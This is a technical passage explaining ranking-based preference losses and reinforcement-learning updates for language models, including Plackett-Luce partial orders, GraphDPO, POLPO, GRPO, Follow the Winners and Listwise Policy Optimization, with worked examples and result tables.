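The number of rankings compatible with a partial order grows quickly. If ten of twenty responses pass a check, those ten can be ranked in 3.6 million orders. The order of the failures drops out of the likelihood, as it does when a judge ranks only the top few, but the order of the passes does not, because each choice changes the total worth of the remaining responses.

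Ma and colleagues avoid the sum with the Gumbel account of the model, and the race between clocks shows why their method works. The upper group finishes ahead if all its clocks ring before any clock in the lower group. The first ring in the lower group comes at a random time $t$, with a rate equal to that group's total worth $W$. By then, the clock of an upper response with worth $w_i$ has rung with probability $1 - e^{-w_i t}$. For a given $t$ the upper clocks are independent, so these probabilities multiply. The quantity $u = e^{-Wt}$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and averaging over it gives

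$$P(\text{upper group ahead}) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in \text{upper}} \left(1 - u^{w_i/W}\right) du$$

For A and B above C, this is the integral of $(1-u^4)(1-u^2)$, which is 0.610 as before. A computer can approximate the integral by evaluating the product at a few values of $u$. In this example, averaging the product at the midpoints of four equal intervals already gives 0.610.

With several ordered groups, such as star ratings, the probability is a product of such integrals, one for each group except the bottom one. If there are $N$ items and the largest of the other groups has $S$ members, the computation needed for a fixed accuracy falls from the order of $N + S!$ to $N + S^3$. Ma and colleagues used the method to train networks that rank around a million possible labels for a document. In simulations, it also recovered the true rewards better than the alternatives they tried.

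### One winner and several losers

The sum is trivial when one response beats all the others and the losers are unranked, because only the first choice counts. *STAIF* applies this loss to requirements that a program can't check, such as an encouraging tone. A language model wrote one response that met all the requirements in an instruction. It wrote three more from versions of the instruction that left out half the requirements, left out all of them, or reversed their meaning.

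Training with all three losers worked better than training with one. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the share of prompts on which the response met every instruction rose from 76.3% to 79.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 76.5% to 80.1% for Tulu3-8B. On IFBench, whose constraints are less like the training data, it rose from 34.0% to 38.4% for Qwen and from 31.6% to 35.0% for Tulu. After a second stage of reinforcement learning on requirements a program could check, the advantage was between 2 and 3 points.

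These are single runs, and the version with three losers also trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't show whether one choice among four responses is better than three separate pairs. The loss also doesn't use the rough order among the losers, although a response written to half the requirements should usually be better than one written to their opposites.

### A substitute for the exact sum

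Recommendation systems often have several winners, because a user may like five films and ignore the rest. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replace the exact sum for this case with a simpler formula. They imagine $k$ independent draws from all the items, each in proportion to worth, where $k$ is the number of liked items. The formula gives the probability that each liked item comes up exactly once:

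$$P_{\text{mult}} = k! \prod_{i \in \text{liked}} \frac{w_i}{W_{\text{all}}}$$

In the example, with A and B as the liked items, this is $2 \times 4/7 \times 2/7 \approx 0.327$, compared with the exact 0.610. The formula can never exceed the exact probability, because it leaves items in the denominator after the judge would have removed them. Its negative logarithm is therefore an upper bound on the exact loss. If the liked items have total worth $A_+$ and the others $B_-$, the exact probability is at most

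$$\left(1 + \frac{A_+}{B_-}\right)^{k-1}$$

times the approximation. That factor is 7 in the example, so the guarantee is weak there. If the unliked items had a total worth of 60 instead of 1, the factor would be 1.1 and the true ratio about 1.05. The approximation is thus good when the unliked items are numerous or strong, and it gets worse as training succeeds in lowering their scores.

The formula's value is largest when all the liked items have equal worths, so maximizing it also pulls their worths together, much as random tie-breaking does. In the example, this pushes A down by 0.143, B up by 0.429 and C down by 0.286. The effect may do little harm in a recommender that should suggest everything a user likes, but it could make a language model less likely to give the best correct answer.

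The table gives results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on three collections. The measure is the normalized discounted cumulative gain of the top five recommendations, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Model | DPO, one pair | One winner, several losers | All winner-loser pairs | Mult-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | 0.5B | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| | 3B | 0.087 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
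| MovieLens | 0.5B | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| | 3B | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| Reddit | 0.5B | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.110 |
| | 3B | 0.092 | 0.104 | 0.115 | 0.137 |

The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.0035, so the lead over all pairs is clear on Reddit but small in some other rows. On MovieLens, a model trained only to imitate recorded choices scored 0.066 at the smaller size and 0.075 at the larger, about the same as Mult-DPO. Splitting the MovieLens items into four levels by rating, with one such formula for each boundary, raised the smaller model's score from 0.065 to 0.073.

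Zhu and colleagues call the exact sum intractable, and they computed it only for users with at most three liked items. The integral makes the sum practical to compute for much larger groups. Years earlier, Ma and colleagues had compared the integral with a 2010 method by Hino and colleagues that used the same lower bound, and the integral recovered the true rewards better.

### Local choices on a preference graph

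GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, introduced, represents the feedback as a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it beats. Tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response that beats at least one other takes part in a softmax choice against only those it beats. If $D(i)$ is the set of responses that response $i$ beats, its loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in D(i)} e^{s_j}}$$

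and the loss for the prompt is the average of these terms. When the responses fall into ordered groups, the computation grows only in proportion to their number.

For a full ranking, each local choice is one stage of the Plackett-Luce model, so the product of the choices is the exact ranking probability. With a tie, the product generally differs from the exact probability. In the example, A beats C with probability 4/5 and B beats C with probability 2/3. Their product is 0.533, while the exact probability is 0.610. The product is wrong because it treats the two contests as independent, whereas in a Plackett-Luce ranking C finishing low makes both wins more likely. Liu and colleagues state that the loss is also a likelihood for ordered groups if the steps between groups are independent, but this assumes a different model of groups from ordinary Plackett-Luce. For other partial orders, they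 call the loss a surrogate.

They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight sampled responses per prompt. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 competition problems and APPS programming tasks. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

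| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO, best and worst response | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO, ties in arbitrary order | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

In this comparison PRO is the full-ranking loss, which has to put tied responses in some order. GraphDPO's lead of 3.6 to 5.1 points over PRO seems to support leaving ties open, although the two losses also differ in how they combine several winners. A test with only two responses per prompt removes that second difference. Both losses reduce to DPO when one answer is right and the other wrong, so they differ only in how they treat ties. In that test, GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO 86.7%. This gap of about 27 problems out of 1,319, from one training run each, is the most direct evidence here that arbitrary tie-breaking does harm.

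When a correct reference solution is available, a developer can add it to the graph above the responses it is better than. Doing this raised the GSM8K score from 88.8% to 91.8% with two responses per prompt, but only from 92.4% to 92.8% with eight, where the policy's own responses usually included a correct answer already.

### Responses that pass different tests

On APPS, GraphDPO ordered programs by the fraction of tests they passed. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 therefore ranks above one that passes only test 3, although each passes a test the other fails. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule called Pareto dominance, under which one response beats another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If a third program passes only test 1, the first program beats it,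 but the second isn't ranked against either of them.

Their method, partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO), uses DPO scores and minimises the negative logarithm of the exact sum over compatible rankings. Pareto comparisons don't always sort responses into ordered groups, so one integral per group is not enough. POLPO instead builds the sum from smaller sets. Let $H(R)$ be the probability of ranking the set $R$ without breaking a known comparison. The next response must be one that nothing left in $R$ beats, so

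$$H(R) = \sum_{i \text{ unbeaten in } R} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in R} w_j}\; H(R \setminus \{i\}), \qquad H(\varnothing) = 1$$

For A and B above C, this gives $4/7 \times 2/3 + 2/7 \times 4/5 = 0.610$. The denominator has to include beaten responses such as C, because without them the probability would always be 1 and there would be nothing to learn. A set of eight responses has 256 subsets, compared with 40,320 rankings. In the coding experiments, the calculation added less than 0.1% to the training time.

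A toy task shows what the stricter rule can add. A small policy had to complete a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 was a separate test. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples, in all five runs on each of three versions of the task. GRPO never reached 90% in 512,000 samples when only full success was rewarded. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, it did so in seven of the fifteen runs. On the version with 3 and 11, the policy trained with this second reward passed 98% of the tests on average at one point in training, but it almost never got 33 right, the only input divisible by both.

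The results with language models are less dramatic. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the response passed every check. MBPP and APPS test programming, while IFM5 and MulDimIF test whether a model follows instructions with several constraints.

| Method | MBPP, 0.6B | MBPP, 4B | APPS, 1.5B | IFM5, 4B | MulDimIF, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, full success | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 | 88.3 |
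| GRPO, fraction passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
| DPO, all Pareto pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| GraphDPO | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 | 59.6 | 89.7 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 |

The last three methods learn from the same comparisons, so the differences between them come mostly from the loss. The exact sum beats split pairs by 4 to 5 points in two columns and by less than 2 in the others. The APPS figures come from one run per method and the other figures from three. When POLPO used the exact sum but ordered responses by the fraction of tests passed, it scored 42.0% on MBPP with the smaller model and 67.4% with the larger. The Pareto rule seems to account for most of the gain over GRPO with the smaller model, but the difference with the larger model is within the noise.

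GraphDPO does worse than GRPO in all three programming columns, but it beat GRPO by four points on APPS in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different base models, selections of problems and rules for ordering programs, so they don't show which method is better for code.

POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another. Such groups tend to become more common as the number of tests grows, because each program in a pair is then more likely to pass some test that the other fails. A reward for the fraction of tests passed would still separate many of these programs, but it would treat all tests as equally important.

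### When the recorded ranking is wrong

A developer can leave a pair unordered only when they know its order is in doubt. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* deals with rankings that look complete but may contain errors. The method replaces each recorded ranking $\sigma^\star$ with an uncertainty set of all distributions over rankings that give $\sigma^\star$ a probability of at least $1-\rho$, where the developer chooses the radius $\rho$. Training then minimises the highest average loss under any distribution in the set.

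The worst distribution puts the whole probability $\rho$ on the ranking with the highest loss, so the robust loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(\sigma^\star) + \rho\, \max_{\sigma} \mathcal{L}(\sigma)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\sigma)$ is the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss for the ranking $\sigma$. Finding the maximum does not require trying all $K!$ rankings. The numerators of the ranking probability have the same product in any order, and the denominators are largest when the strongest responses stay until last. The worst ranking therefore lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. For the recorded ranking ABC it is CBA, and with $\rho = 0.1$ the loss is $0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 3.04 \approx 1.17$.

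With two responses, the robust loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the gap between the scores stops growing at $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, whereas under the ordinary loss it would keep growing. The method limits the model's confidence in every ranking, without identifying which ones are wrong.

The mathematical guarantee is about minimising the robust loss, and doesn't establish that the resulting policy will be good when the labels are wrong. If the candidate responses are fixed and the logarithm of the policy is linear in its parameters, up to normalisation, the robust loss is convex. A standard algorithm then gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible loss after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. If the policy generates its own candidates during training, training is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes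 no longer help much, which need not be the best policy.

The experiments used rankings of four responses and corrupted some of the training labels, either by swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest scores or by moving a lower response to the top. The table shows agreement with clean rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

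| Training labels | 0.6B, ordinary | 0.6B, $\rho=0.05$ | 0.6B, $\rho=0.10$ | 8B, ordinary | 8B, $\rho=0.05$ | 8B, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Close pair swapped in all | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong top response in 40% | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
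| Wrong top response in all | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With clean labels, a radius of 0.05 lowers $\tau$ by 0.012 for the smaller model and 0.015 for the larger, so fewer than one pair in a hundred changes to the wrong order. The same radius raises $\tau$ in all eight noisy conditions, though by less than 0.02 in six of them. A radius of 0.10 does worse than the ordinary loss in seven of the eight.

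These gains more likely come from the limit on confidence than from the uncertainty set. With 40% of the labels corrupted, a set that allows for 5% errors is much too small to contain the true distribution. The limit on confidence would also explain why too large a radius does harm.

The ordinary Plackett-Luce loss is somewhat robust when the top response is wrong in every training ranking. In that setting, it scored 0.119 and 0.103 for the two models, while DPO trained on one chosen and one rejected response scored 0.036 and 0.039. The later stages of a ranking still contain correct comparisons even when the top response is wrong.

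In a second set of experiments, the policy generated its own candidates and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 compared the 8-billion-parameter model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. With the ordinary loss, the model won 25.0% of the time after training on pairs and 23.8% after training on rankings of four. A radius of 0.05 raised these figures to 27.7% and 28.9%. The best radius for the smaller model was 0.02, so a developer has to tune the radius, preferably against rankings known to be clean.

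## Ranking groups of sampled responses during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own responses. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, and a program or a reward model gives each one a numerical score. The developer updates the policy using either the sizes of the scores or only their order, then samples again.

### Comparing each response with its group

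Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the sizes. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, describe it as the main representative of the dominant approach to training on answers that a program can check. For a group of $K$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of response $k$ is

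$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and the update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k\, \nabla \log \pi(y_k \mid x)$$

GRPO makes responses with rewards above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. PPO is similar, but it compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, which takes up memory. Using the group's average avoids the need for this network but requires several responses to the same prompt.

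The table compares GRPO's pushes on the three answers about the sky with those from the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the ranking ABC, for the case where the policy's scores equal the example's rewards.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1.225 | 0 | −1.225 |
| Plackett-Luce likelihood | +0.429 | +0.048 | −0.476 |

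B's reward is exactly average, so GRPO gives it zero advantage, while the likelihood raises B slightly because it beats C. More importantly, GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards, so they keep favouring A throughout training as long as the policy samples all three answers. But if judges sometimes disagree, the likelihood reaches a point where it stops raising A.

Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so rewards a hundredth as large as those in the example would give the same advantages. This can do harm because a group of nearly identical responses can produce as strong an update as a group with real differences. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason.

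When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. If one response among eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. With four correct responses, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

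Developers often take more than one gradient step on the same group. GRPO then multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, and limits how much this ratio can affect the update. With a limit of 0.2, which Qu and colleagues used, a token in a good response stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than when it was sampled.

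### Training as inference from a ranking

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive both DPO and GRPO by treating training as a problem of inference. The standard version of this idea imagines an event, "success", whose probability given a response is proportional to $e^{r}$. If we learn that success occurred, Bayes' rule changes the policy's probabilities to

$$\pi(y \mid \text{success}) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{r(y)}$$

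which is the formula for the best policy with $\beta = 1$ and the current policy as the reference.

De Vries and colleagues replace success with a comparison. The policy draws a batch $B$ of $N$ responses, and the observation is either a ranking of the whole batch or just its winner. Let $\Phi(B)$ be the probability of that observation given the batch. For any new policy $q$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{B \sim \pi}[\Phi(B)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{B \sim q}[\log \Phi(B)] - N\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

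Training raises the right-hand side. The first term is higher for policies whose batches make the observed comparison likely, and the second keeps $q$ near the old policy. The factor $N$ appears because the policy draws the responses independently.

For a batch of two responses, let $\Phi$ be the Plackett-Luce probability of the observed order, $w_1/(w_1 + w_2)$. The loss $-\log \Phi$ is exactly the DPO loss if each worth is the exponential of the response's DPO score. The framework allows any positive worths, so the match depends on this choice.

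GRPO comes from observing only the winner, with worths $e^{R}$. The log-probability that response $n$ wins is

$$\alpha_n = R_n - \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{R_k}$$

In the example, this is −0.56 for A, −1.25 for B and −1.95 for C. After some simplification, these numbers become the weights on the three responses in the policy's update. They are all negative, so each response is pushed down, the best one least. Jensen's inequality implies that the logarithm of the sum is at least as large as the average reward, so

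$$\alpha_n \;\le\; R_n - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

The right-hand side is GRPO's advantage before the division. In the example it exceeds $\alpha_n$ by 1.25 for every response.

GRPO is therefore less closely connected to the choice model than DPO is. It replaces the weights of the winner-only objective with an upper bound, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that maximising an upper bound need not maximise the quantity it bounds.

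They also write that a full Plackett-Luce ranking dampens updates at both ends of the batch. This refers to a calculation in which the rewards fix the worths and each response contributes the log-probability of winning its stage, not to the likelihood gradient in the table above, which is largest in magnitude for A and C. Even for that calculation, the claim is false in the example, where the contributions are −0.56, −0.41 and 0, and the top response has the largest in magnitude.

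### How noise in the reward affects training

The same behaviour can earn different rewards. For example, an agent that repairs software may succeed or fail depending on parts of the system it cannot observe. To measure how a training rule treats such noise, de Vries and colleagues use the certainty equivalent, the fixed reward that the rule would treat the same as the noisy one. The risk offset is the certainty equivalent minus the average reward.

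GRPO subtracts the group mean, which is a linear operation, so noise averages out and the offset is zero. In this sense GRPO is risk-neutral. The proof does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which depends on the noisy rewards.

Under the exact winner-only objective, by contrast, normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ produces an offset of $\sigma^2/2$, which has no upper limit. Suppose C's reward still averages 0 but has a standard deviation of 2. The objective then ranks C as if it always earned 2, which puts it above A, which always earns 1.386.

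For a rule based on pairwise comparisons, what matters is how often a response beats a random competitor. If the competitors' rewards are normal with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, a response with average reward $\mu$ has the certainty equivalent

$$\mu_0 + (\mu - \mu_0)\, \frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

Noise therefore pulls every response towards the competitors' average, but never past it. With $\mu_0 = 0$, $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{3}$, the fraction is 1/2, so an average reward of 2 counts as 1 and an average of −2 counts as −1. De Vries and colleagues call this bounded risk-seeking, but under the formula it is risk-seeking only for below-average responses, since noise lowers the standing of above-average ones.

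They tested these predictions on a choice between two options. The better option earned an average of 10 with little noise, and the other earned an average of 0 with noise that they varied widely. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the worse option beats a reward of 10 about 16% of the time. At 1,000, it does so almost half the time, so comparisons barely favour the better option. As the formula predicts, both DPO and their own rank-based method ended up choosing the two options about equally often when the noise was extreme. GRPO still found the better option, but only with a learning rate that shrank as the noise grew, which required 32 times as many training steps.

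The theory did not predict that DPO would fail at lower noise levels than the pairwise version of the team's method, because it gives both the same risk offset. The team attributes the difference to how quickly DPO's loss concentrates the policy, which the analysis leaves out.

If every reward is either 0 or 1, a response's average reward is its chance of success. Any rule that favours higher rewards then orders responses by that chance, regardless of how the rule treats risk. This limits what the team's experiments on language models can show about risk, because their rewards depend only on success or failure, apart from a small penalty for formatting errors.

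### Keeping the winners

De Vries and colleagues propose Follow the Winners for agents that act on live systems. GRPO would need several attempts from the same starting point, which is impractical if the developer cannot restore the system to its earlier state. Follow the Winners makes one attempt per prompt and stores recent attempts in a buffer. It repeatedly draws $C$ attempts from the buffer at random, keeps the $K$ with the highest rewards, and trains the policy to imitate them, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In their notation, $K$ is the number kept, not the number ranked.

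Let rank 1 be the best of the $N$ attempts in the buffer. The probability that a kept attempt has rank $r$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \frac{\binom{r-1}{j}\,\binom{N-r}{C-1-j}}{\binom{N}{C}}$$

Each term of the sum is the fraction of all possible draws that contain the attempt of rank $r$, $j$ better attempts and $C-1-j$ worse ones. For example, if the buffer holds four attempts and each draw has two attempts and one winner, there are six possible pairs. The best attempt wins in three of them, the second-best in two, the third in one and the worst in none. The table shows how other settings change the selection.

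| Drawn ($C$) | Kept ($K$) | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

The probabilities are polynomials in the rank, so they would be the same if the best attempt had earned a thousand times as much. A single very large reward therefore cannot dominate the update the way it can when weights are exponential in the reward. Plackett-Luce plays a part in the theory, but the algorithm only sorts rewards and never computes a ranking probability.

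A draw can mix responses to different prompts, so rewards must be comparable across prompts. Rewards from a program that checks for success are comparable, but those from a reward model fitted to rankings are not, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged. With such a reward model, the filter could keep a poor response to one prompt over a good response to another.

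De Vries and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. They sampled attempts in groups of five and ran each setting five times. With one or two winners per group, Follow the Winners learned about as fast as GRPO and PPO. It used one or two GPUs, while GRPO used two and PPO used four, but it had to store 2,000 past attempts in ordinary memory. With three winners, the success rate rose to about 40% and then collapsed.

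The team blames the all-or-nothing reward. When a draw contains fewer than three successes, failures fill the remaining places and the policy imitates them. At a success rate of 40%, this happens in 68% of draws, and failures make up 37% of the imitated attempts, compared with only 8% when each draw has one winner. Even with three winners, though, 63% of the imitated attempts would be successes, more than in the buffer, so the filter should help on average. Imitating these failures therefore explains slow learning better than it explains a collapse. The team describes the collapse as a small-sample effect, which larger draws and buffers reduce while slowing learning.

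The other language task was Search-R1, where a 3-billion-parameter model answers questions using a search tool. Follow the Winners, keeping one attempt out of four, answered 35.46% of more than 50,000 test questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three runs. The published figures are 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. De Vries and colleagues did not rerun these methods, and their search server used a compressed index, so they claim only that their method matches the published results.

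### Aiming at a target distribution

Qu and colleagues start from the opposite end, with GRPO's rewards, and also arrive at a softmax over the group. For the $K$ sampled responses, they define the policy's share for each one as

$$P_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_k = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the group. This is a Plackett-Luce first choice, using the DPO score with $\beta = 1$ and the sampling policy as the reference. Before the first update, every share is $1/K$.

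They then choose the target shares $w_k$ that maximise the average reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence from the current shares. The solution is the best-policy formula restricted to the group. Starting from equal shares, it gives

$$w_k = \frac{e^{R_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R_j/\tau}}$$

A program can compute this exactly, because the sum has only $K$ terms instead of one for every possible text.

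Qu and colleagues prove that the first step of GRPO is already a step towards such a target. It is the gradient step that reduces $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, w)$ when all the shares are equal. The number by which a method divides the rewards acts as the temperature $\tau$. MaxRL, another method they study, divides by the group's mean reward. In the example, the targets are:

| Method | $\tau$ | A | B | C |
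|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| MaxRL | 0.693 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| GRPO | 0.566 | 0.725 | 0.213 | 0.063 |

The target for Dr. GRPO is the set of probabilities with which a Plackett-Luce judge would pick each response first.

After the first step, the shares are no longer equal and GRPO only approximates the gradient. Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO) computes it exactly, and can also minimise the divergence in the other direction, the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, P)$. With the forward KL, each response's push is $w_k - P_k$. At $\tau = 1$ the pushes start at +0.238, −0.048 and −0.190, and they shrink to zero as the shares reach the target.

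That stopping point applies to only one group. When the policy samples a new group, the shares are equal again and LPO sets a new target. Under ideal updates at $\tau = 1$, each round doubles the odds of A over B, so ten rounds multiply them by 1,024. LPO therefore keeps moving the policy towards the response with the highest reward, as GRPO does.

Qu and colleagues trained models on number puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry, with eight responses per prompt. They ran LPO at the same temperature as each baseline, so that only the update differed. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single response, and Pass@k is the percentage of problems that at least one of k responses solves.

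| Model and baseline | Pass@1: baseline | Forward LPO | Reverse LPO | Pass@k: baseline | Forward LPO | Reverse LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| 1.7B, Dr. GRPO | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| 1.7B, MaxRL | 32.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 42.8 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| 8B, GRPO | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| 8B, Dr. GRPO | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 56.9 |
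| 8B, MaxRL | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 60.3 |

The forward version's Pass@1 is 0.4 to 2.8 points higher than its baseline's in every row. The larger model with Dr. GRPO's temperature is the exception to the general pattern, since both versions of LPO score below the baseline on Pass@k and the reverse version also scores below it on Pass@1. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

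Two further tests help explain the gains. When the team took only one gradient step per group, the reverse version's training curve was almost identical to GRPO's, as the theory predicts, so its advantage must come from later steps on the same group. The team also tried imitating each response separately, weighted by its target share, without making the responses compete in a softmax. Performance dropped sharply, which suggests that other methods that only imitate may also perform poorly. One weakness of this variant is that it also imitates wrong responses. With one correct response in eight, GRPO's temperature still puts a quarter of the weight on the seven wrong ones. Follow the Winners mostly avoids this problem when it keeps a single winner.

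LPO resembles the ranking losses that extend DPO, but Qu and colleagues distinguish it from them because it doesn't model a judge. A Plackett-Luce loss is used to find rewards that make a given order probable, whereas in LPO the rewards are given and the target is calculated from them. With two responses and rewards of 1 and 0, minimizing the DPO loss keeps widening the gap between the scores, while forward LPO at $\tau = 1$ has a target share of 73% for the better response. The two methods are still closely connected, because if a Plackett-Luce judge with rewards $R/\tau$ named the best response in the group many times, the average top-choice loss would be the forward LPO loss, up to a constant.

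### When the policy's output is a ranking

In web search, the ranking can be the policy's action. The policy gives each page a score, draws an order from the Plackett-Luce model, and earns a reward for the whole list:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, \rho_{y_k}\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of places shown, $\theta_k$ is the weight of place $k$, and $\rho_d$ is the relevance of page $d$. The exact gradient is a sum over all possible rankings, so a program has to estimate it from samples. The plain method multiplies the gradient of a sampled ranking's log-probability by that ranking's total reward. If an excellent first page accounts for most of the reward, this method also credits the poor pages below it.

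*Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* introduces a better estimator, PL-Rank. For one sampled ranking, the push on the score of page $d$ is

$$\sum_{k > \text{rank}(d)} \theta_k \rho_{y_k} \;+ \sum_{k \le \text{rank}(d)} \pi(d \mid y_{1:k-1}) \Big(\theta_k \rho_d - \sum_{x \ge k} \theta_x \rho_{y_x}\Big)$$

where all the sums stop at the last place shown. The first part credits the page with the reward earned below it. The second part considers each place that the page could have taken. It multiplies the probability of choosing the page there by the difference between what the page would have earned in that place and what the list earned from there down.

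Suppose three pages have worths of 4, 2 and 1, only the top place counts, and only the third page is relevant. In six samples out of seven, an irrelevant page comes first and the reward is zero, so the plain method learns nothing. In these samples, PL-Rank raises the third page's score by $1/7 \times (1 - 0) \approx 0.143$, because it uses the page's known relevance to calculate the reward it would have earned in first place. Averaged over all samples, both methods change the three pages' scores by −0.082, −0.041 and +0.122.

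In tests on three large search datasets, the plain method needed about 1,000 sampled rankings per query to get close to the best performance. Crediting each page only with the reward from its own position down reduced this to 100. PL-Rank did even better with 10 samples on two of the datasets. It also took less time for the same number of samples. With 100 samples, one pass through the largest dataset took 7.0 minutes, compared with 8.7 for the plain method.

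PL-Rank needs relevance labels for pages that the policy did not show. Those labels don't exist for responses that a language model didn't write, so the estimator can't replace GRPO for ordinary text. PL-Rank could help a policy that orders a fixed list of candidates whose quality is already known.

### Order or size

An update that uses only the order of the rewards stays the same under any change of scale that preserves that order. Suppose a reward model outputs the worths 4, 2 and 1 instead of their logarithms. The ranking is still ABC, but GRPO's advantages change from +1.225, 0 and −1.225 to +1.336, −0.267 and −1.069, so B now gets pushed down. If nobody knows which scale is right, this change is arbitrary. Using only the order doesn't help, however, when the reward model ranks the wrong response higher.

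Ranking rewards by order also protects against extreme values. In another test, de Vries and colleagues gave a policy ten options with heavy-tailed rewards, in which a few draws were far larger than the rest. GRPO failed to find the best option when the tails were heavy, while DPO and Follow the Winners remained stable. The test suited ranking because each option's rewards were a scaled version of the others', so the best option won more than half of its comparisons with any other. Clipping extreme rewards is simpler and keeps the spacing between ordinary ones.

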